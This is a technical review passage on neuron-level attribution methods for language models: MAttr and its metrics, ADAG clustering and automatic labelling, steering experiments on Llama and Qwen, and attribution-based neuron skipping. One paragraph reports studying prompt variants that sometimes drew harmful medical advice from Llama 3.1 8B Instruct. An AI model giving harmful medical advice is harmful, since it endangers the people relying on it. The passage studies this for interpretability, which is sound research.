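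Both kinds of neuron could have high attribution scores for "Monday", but most of the core's contribution would cancel if the target were "Monday" minus "Tuesday".

### Learning the ranking directly

If the purpose of a ranking is to pass the faithfulness test, a program can train the ranking on that test. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues do this with a method called MAttr. Every node $n$ has a score $s_n$ that starts at zero, and the model's own weights never change. Each training step works as follows:

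1. Pick a random number $k$ of nodes to keep, and a random pair of inputs.
2. Give each node a mask value between 0 and 1, $\alpha_n = \sigma(s_n + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Choose the constant $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to $k$.
3. Run the model on the original input, setting each node to $\alpha_n a_n + (1-\alpha_n)\,b_n$. Here $a_n$ is the value it computes in this run and $b_n$ is its value on the contrasting input.
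4. Compute the target, run a backward pass to the scores, and adjust them to raise the target.

Suppose three nodes have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Keeping one node gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and keeping two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask value rises with $k$, the number of nodes kept, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. Older mask-learning methods train a mask for one circuit size at a time, and covering a range of sizes took them about 50 times as much compute in the paper's tests.

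MAttr is closely related to IG. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, its expected scores are proportional to a weighted form of IG minus the average over all nodes. Later steps go beyond IG by measuring each gradient while the other nodes are partly replaced according to the current ranking.

The neuron-level tests ran Llama 3.1 8B on the four agreement templates and four arithmetic tasks involving numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The scores use a metric called CPR, where higher is better. The averages below come from the paper's results for each task.

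| Method | Agreement | Arithmetic | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IG | 1.81 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Attribution patching | 1.77 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| AttnLRP | 1.92 | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| Best older mask-learning method | 6.05 | 3.48 | 4.76 |
| MAttr | 6.50 | 5.94 | 6.22 |

The paper gives no neuron-level score for RelP. MAttr does much better than the gradient methods, but on the agreement tasks most of its lead comes simply from learning a mask, since the older method, which also learns one, does nearly as well there.

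MAttr also leads the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025 to compare ways of finding circuits. In September 2026, MAttr's average score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores are for edges between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so they aren't evidence about single neurons.

### Why a score can be above 1

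CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from almost nothing to the whole model:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{Faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{Faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is now the share of nodes or edges in the circuit. CMD is the benchmark's other metric, and lower is better.

A random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25 because its faithfulness stays near 0 until half the nodes are in the circuit, then rises to 1. CPR exceeds 1 when circuits produce a larger logit difference than the full model. MAttr trains its scores to raise that difference, so it learns to put neurons that oppose the answer at the end of the ranking.

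A neuron ranking can improve on CPR while getting worse on CMD. If faithfulness is 1 at every circuit size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0, which is a perfect CMD. If faithfulness rises to 6 at nearly every size, CPR improves to about 6 and CMD worsens to about 5. CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so MAttr's average CPR of 6.22 for neurons implies an average CMD of at least 5.2. A random ranking with a CPR of 0.25 can have a CMD of about 0.75, so MAttr's neuron ranking would be much worse than random by CMD. MAttr is good at finding neurons that push towards the answer, but its circuits don't reproduce the model's normal behaviour at most sizes.

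The RelP study reports CMD, so its numbers aren't comparable with MAttr's. For edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.08 for both RelP and plain attribution patching, 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.74 for a random order. RelP's advantage in the agreement study therefore largely disappears with these larger units.

RelP does worse when measured by CPR. With whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, *Matryoshka Attribution* reports an average of 0.72 for RelP on the validation data, compared with 1.30 for IG with 10 steps, 1.32 for AttnLRP and 2.06 for MAttr. Letting the gradient flow through RelP's queries and keys raised its score only to 0.85. These results don't contradict the agreement study, which used different units, tasks and metrics, but RelP's success with neurons in short agreement sentences may not carry over to other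 tasks.

CPR also gives little information about small circuits. Half of its area comes from circuits with more than half of the nodes, and the smallest circuit it tests has 0.1% of them. For a six-token prompt, that is about 2,750 neuron nodes, far more than the 200 that gave near-perfect results in the agreement study.

To measure small circuits better, the paper introduces a second metric, compactness, which is how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this metric, MAttr is ahead of IG or close behind, depending on the type of node. Training with small values of $k$ more often puts MAttr ahead, but lowers its average CPR for neurons from 6.22 to 3.90. MAttr therefore offers much less of an advantage for finding the few hundred most important neurons than you would expect from its CPR.

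### An impossibility result and a reply

In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem that seems to undermine many attribution methods. As Arora and colleagues describe it, a method that is complete (the conservation property above) and linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes near the current input. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate effects, each input gets the score it would have if its own effect were the whole output. IG is both complete and linear.

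A neuron's score does not determine how the target would change if the neuron became slightly more active. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2, its baseline is 0, and the target rises from 0 to 2 between them. Any complete method has to give the neuron a score of 2. But at an activation of 2, the target could still be rising, could have levelled off, or could be falling after a peak of 3. Slightly more activation would then raise the target, leave it unchanged or lower it, respectively. By linearity, the same problem arises with many neurons whose effects add up.

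The score of 2 correctly predicts the effect of setting this neuron to zero. The theorem is mainly a reason for caution when using scores to predict the effect of making a neuron slightly stronger or weaker.

*Matryoshka Attribution* replies that the theorem doesn't apply to MAttr, because the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding 10 to every MAttr score leaves the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning and the method can't be complete. Linearity fails when there is only one node, because the mask has to equal $k$ whatever the score is, so the score never moves from zero. Arora and colleagues add that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend methods that directly optimise the task of interest, as MAttr does.

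The reply is correct, but avoiding the theorem's assumptions doesn't make a method accurate. MAttr optimises the logit difference when other nodes take their values from a contrasting input. Its scores could still be poor predictors of other effects, such as what happens when a neuron fires 10% more strongly. Faithfulness tests don't depend on the theorem, because they measure the effect of an intervention directly.

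### From templates to free text

MAttr learns one score for each neuron at each position and shares it across all the training texts. This works for templates such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the second word is always the subject, so a neuron's score at that position has a stable meaning. In free text, the second word could be anything, and a shorter document has no position 5,000. The averaged scores in the agreement study have the same limitation, but RelP and the other gradient methods can also score a single text.

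A researcher could train MAttr on one document, but the scores would apply only to that document. In the neuron-level tests, training took 5,000 steps with one backward pass each. At the earlier estimate of a minute per pass for 131,072 tokens, that would take about three and a half days. The scores would again take up 120 GB, and the Adam optimiser used in these tests stores two more numbers for each score, which brings the total to 360 GB before counting the activations. The researcher would also need a contrasting text of the same length or some other source of replacement values.

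Giving each neuron a single score for all positions would avoid the alignment problem, require only 458,752 scores, and work for texts of any length. But a neuron would then have the same score at "Colosseum" as at "the", and keeping it would mean keeping it everywhere. For future work, Arora and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach, training a second model that reads the prompt or the language model's internal state and predicts scores for that input. Such a predictor could in principle handle free text, but it would need its own faithfulness tests on inputs much longer than six words.

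## What have neuron attributions been used for?

Arora and colleagues have used neuron scores to explain how a model answers short questions. They have since automated most of the manual work of producing these explanations. Another team uses similar scores to skip unimportant neurons while a model generates text.

### From 257 neurons to six groups

A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found learned features for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

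They scored the neurons with RelP against a baseline of zero, using the sum of the top five logits as the target. The 0.5% threshold kept 257 neurons. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset at many token positions and seemed to carry no information about the task.

The team interpreted the 257 neurons using descriptions that Choi and colleagues at Transluce had generated automatically in 2024. The team picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

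| Group | Neurons | Layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The groups match the categories from the Claude study, but sorting the neurons into them took some judgement. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Picking neurons by their descriptions also favours those that fit a plausible explanation. The other 234 neurons passed the same threshold, and the case study doesn't test how much of the answer the 23 selected neurons could produce alone.

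The team tested each group's role by steering, which means multiplying the group's activations by a number and letting the rest of the model recompute. A multiplier of 0 switches the neurons off, 2 doubles their activations, and a negative number reverses the sign. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

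These results support the proposed roles, but the test was lenient because the team chose a separate multiplier for each group, anywhere from −4 to 4. At −4, an activation of 2 becomes −8, which may be far outside the neuron's normal range. A group that can change the answer at −4 might make little difference when it is switched off.

The test of a single neuron is more convincing. The highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues steered it on all 50 questions in their dataset, using multipliers from 0 to 2. On more than half of them, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So a neuron they had chosen on one question played the same role on many others, and showing this didn't require extreme multipliers.

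### Sorting neurons automatically

ADAG automates the sorting and labelling. Arora and colleagues compare two neurons on one prompt using the harmonic-mean similarity of the neurons' attribution profiles, described earlier, which keeps neurons with opposite effects on the logits apart. This matters for steering, because if a group mixed the two kinds, switching off one kind would cancel much of the effect of switching off the other.

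The program averages these similarities over the prompts where both neurons pass the threshold. If there are no such prompts, the pair's similarity is 0. The result is a matrix $A$ with one entry for each pair of neurons.

Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups. It treats the matrix as a network in which similar neurons have strong links, and computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

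where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of $A$. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a set of coordinates, and strongly linked neurons get similar ones. If neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, neurons 3 and 4 have 0.8, and all other pairs have 0, then neurons 1 and 2 land on one point and neurons 3 and 4 on another. A standard method called k-means then groups nearby points. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the state capitals.

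Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with simpler methods. With 64 groups, 0.0% of neuron pairs within ADAG's groups had entirely opposite effects on the logits, compared with 10.3% when k-means was run directly on the joined profiles. The k-means groups were also far more unequal in size. But ADAG's groups aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and distinct groups, so many neurons could plausibly belong to a neighbouring group.

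### Descriptions written and scored by language models

ADAG gives each group two descriptions, one of the input tokens that drive it and one of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. For the input description, a fine-tuned Llama model reads the prompts with the most important tokens marked and proposes a description. A second model is given only the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts the attribution of every token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. For the output description, Claude Haiku 4.5 both proposes the description and makes the predictions. ADAG generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words.

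The team compared these descriptions with those of one human expert, using eight groups that people had made from the Dallas circuit.

| Average score over eight groups | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On inputs, the annotator and the language model each won four of the eight groups. On outputs, the language model won seven and tied one. But the comparison covered only one annotator and one circuit. The language model's result was also the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score that the table reports, and raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 had substantially improved the input scores. A person who could write 20 descriptions and keep the best would probably score higher too. For outputs, Claude Haiku both wrote the model's descriptions and judged both sides, so the judging may have favoured its own wording.

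A good score doesn't guarantee a readable description. For the group that ADAG labels "Dallas Texas", the input description lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" as examples alongside Dallas. The labels also vary, with one group called "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another.

### Steering the automatic groups

Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. The table shows the result of switching off four of ADAG's groups, one at a time. A label beginning with "not" marks a group that suppresses the answers named in the label.

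| Group switched off | Most likely answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin, 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

These effects fit the labels well. But the paper lists 25 groups for this question, and switching off "capital city first token" was the only change that displaced "Austin". In the manual study, five of six groups changed the answer, probably in part because the team could choose the multiplier.

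The "capital city first token" group had a similar effect on two other questions. Switching it off changed the model's answer from "Sacramento" to "California" on one, and raised "Georgia" to 96.5% on the other, where the right answer was "Atlanta". The model seems to prefer "Georgia" on that question even without steering, since "Georgia" stayed on top when the team switched off any other group except one labelled "state name bias". Without that group, "Atlanta" took the lead with 43.6% against 34.0%, so the groups can also help explain a mistake.

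Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas analysis with Qwen3 32B, a model about four times as large, and considered its circuit cleaner overall. Two of the 16 listed groups had large effects. Switching off "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%, and the letter "O" became the top answer, perhaps as the start of "Oklahoma City". Switching off "Sacramento S-capitals" cut it to 1.0%. The team interprets this second group as a general group for capitals, which fits its effect on "Austin" better than the label does. Switching off any of the other 14 groups left "Austin" above 99%.

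### Neurons that track a property across prompts

Steering worked less well on arithmetic. For 18 + 24, ADAG lists more than 50 groups, and neither switching off nor doubling any one of them changed the model's top answer of 42. Some smaller effects made sense, such as the probability of 40 rising to 7.8% when the team switched off a group labelled "correct even sums". Earlier research had found that this model adds numbers with many overlapping heuristics, which would explain why it can do without any one group.

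Researchers can still learn what an arithmetic neuron does by comparing its scores across many problems. In their earlier study, Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose scores track the last digit of the answer. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random sum whose answer ends in a given digit than on a random one whose answer doesn't. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's score is uninformative about that digit.

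Each of the ten digits had at least one neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. One neuron reached 0.998 for sums ending in 2, contributing 3.67% of the target on those sums and almost nothing on the others. As a check, the team also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, as expected if the method isn't finding patterns by chance.

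The automatic descriptions had missed these roles. The neuron for sums ending in 7 was described as being about years in discussions of US presidents, though its examples were years ending in 7. A researcher who picked neurons by their descriptions, as in the Dallas study, could easily have overlooked this neuron.

The same approach worked on 54 questions about opposites in nine languages. It found hundreds of neurons that track the question's language, and tens that track the word's meaning or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. But the team found no single neuron that represents "opposite" in general, whereas one neuron was important across the whole state capitals dataset.

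Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes drew harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups and compared each group's attribution with how often the model answered harmfully. The correlation was about −0.70 for one group and +0.71 for another, each accounting for about half of the variation between prompts. The model tended to answer harmfully less often when the first group's attribution was higher, and more often when the second group's was. Five other groups had correlations of at least 0.65, positive or negative, so a strong correlation alone doesn't identify the neurons responsible. The variants all came from one prompt, so the same neurons may not be informative for other requests.

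### Skipping neurons during generation

Attribution can also be used to choose which neurons to skip when running a model. Song, Yin and colleagues (*Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, MLSys 2026) skip the lowest-scoring MLP neurons and attention heads, chosen separately for each generated token. Older models with simpler activation functions had many neurons that output exactly zero and could be skipped without changing the model's output, but Llama 3 and similar models have almost none.

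A neuron's basic score is its activation times the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to that activation, as in attribution patching with a zero baseline. One backward pass through the full model computes all the scores. However, skipping neurons in early layers changes the activations and gradients in later ones, so some later neurons matter more than their scores suggest.

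To allow for this, Song and colleagues add a correction. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and gradient $g_i$, its new score is

$$x_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x_i|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_k^2},$$

where the sum covers all the neurons in the same layer. The correction without the factor of ½ is their upper bound on the error. They use half of it because the errors they measured in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, averaged 0.467 of the bound.

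Suppose a layer has three neurons with gradients of 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.5. The first neuron has an activation of 2 and a basic score of 0. The second has an activation of 0.5 and a basic score of 0.15. Adding corrections of 0.5 and 0.125 raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.275, so the program would now skip the second neuron before the first.

The proof of the bound assumes conservation, which plain gradients don't satisfy in models with normalisation or gated MLPs. It also assumes that skipping a neuron shifts all the later scores in the same direction. In Phi-2, about 94–95% of them did.

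The correction helped a lot. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The time and memory figures are for the corrected method.

| Share active | BLEU, corrected score | BLEU, basic score | BLEU, largest activations | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
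| All, ordinary model | 26.52 | 26.52 | 26.52 | 6.22 | 30.67 GB |
| 80% | 27.80 | 7.78 | 16.97 | 8.29 | 42.93 GB |
| 60% | 26.08 | 5.00 | 15.80 | 6.09 | 34.29 GB |
| 40% | 21.66 | 3.59 | 11.97 | 4.30 | 24.46 GB |
| 30% | 11.84 | 2.53 | 6.89 | 3.53 | 19.36 GB |

The basic score did worse than keeping the neurons with the largest activations. The size of the corrected method's lead is puzzling, because the printed formula should rank neurons almost the same way as activation size does. In a layer with thousands of neurons, at most 100 can have a gradient as large as a tenth of the square root. For the rest, the corrected score is the activation size times a factor that stays within 20% of its middle value. The code may therefore differ from the printed formula, or the comparison method may select neurons by something other than activation size.

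Song and colleagues report that the method can skip up to 70% of neurons with less than 5% loss in accuracy. They seem to mean 5 BLEU points rather than 5% of the score. With 40% of neurons active, Llama loses 4.86 points, which is 18% of its score. With 30% active, the score of Google's Gemma 2B falls by about half, from 10.72 to 5.29.

BLEU also doesn't reflect some failures. In one example, an answer generated with half the neurons active turned into nonsense partway through but scored 6.01, while the full model's sensible answer scored 6.39. In another, the model with half its neurons active produced only a full stop. Scores fell much more on other tasks. On German-to-English translation, Qwen2.5-7B's score dropped from 48.68 to 28.15 with 80% of neurons active, and to 0.19 with 50%.

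Skipping neurons saves time only when the model skips many of them. Sparse matrices store the position of every number they keep, so with 80% of neurons active the model was slower than the ordinary one and used more memory. With 30% active, Phi-2 took 33% less time and used 43% less memory, but its BLEU score fell from 33.9 to 26.8. The ordinary Llama model used 30.67 GB, about twice what its weights need at 16-bit precision, so the tests probably used 32-bit numbers. If so, switching to 16 bits would save more memory than skipping 70% of the neurons.

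The times also include loading the weights onto the GPU for a single forward pass, and Song and colleagues think most of the saving comes from loading fewer weights. The times therefore don't show how much faster the model would write a long answer, especially since different tokens need different neurons. In deployment, a backward pass for every token would take too much compute, so Song and colleagues propose training a small network to predict which neurons to keep, but they report no separate accuracy results for it.

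Processing long inputs would be harder to speed up this way, because a model normally processes many tokens at once. It can avoid loading a neuron's weights only if none of those tokens uses that neuron. If each token used a random 40% of the neurons, ten tokens together would leave only 0.6% of neurons unused.

### Rankings, magnitudes and edges

These uses depend on different properties of the scores, so a method that works for one may fail for another.

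| Use | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Finding neurons that track a digit | the order of one neuron's scores across prompts |
| Grouping neurons in ADAG | the signs and proportions within each profile |
| Relating attribution to harmful answers | the relative size of a group's scores across prompts |
| Explaining the steps from Dallas to Austin | the highest-scoring neurons and the edges between them |
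| Skipping neurons | the order within each layer, near the cut-off |

Few of these uses need exact magnitudes. Doubling all of a neuron's scores would leave its cosine similarities, correlations and AUROC unchanged. Errors that vary from prompt to prompt do more harm. For example, a method that lost more of the total attribution on longer prompts could make a group of neurons appear to matter less only because the prompt was longer.

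The Dallas explanation is the only one that depends heavily on edges, and steering doesn't test them directly. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons and getting another state's capital shows that these neurons affect the answer, but not that the "Dallas" neurons activate them. A direct test would switch off the "Dallas" neurons and measure the activations of the "Texas" ones.

Skipping neurons requires accurate scores at the bottom of the ranking. An explanation can succeed with a few hundred high-scoring neurons out of millions of nodes, but a program that skips 60% of the neurons must not skip any that matter. Saturation and cancellation are therefore especially damaging here, because they can make an important neuron's score wrongly close to zero.

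None of the three papers applies neuron scores to a long document or to an agent transcript, the record of a model's messages and tool calls as it works through a task. The explanations also relied on many similar prompts: 50 questions about capitals, 10,000 sums or 150 variants of one request. ADAG could run on a single transcript, but it would have to group the neurons using only that example, with no others to average over. To relate a group's attribution to the agent's behaviour, researchers would need many comparable transcripts in which that behaviour varied.
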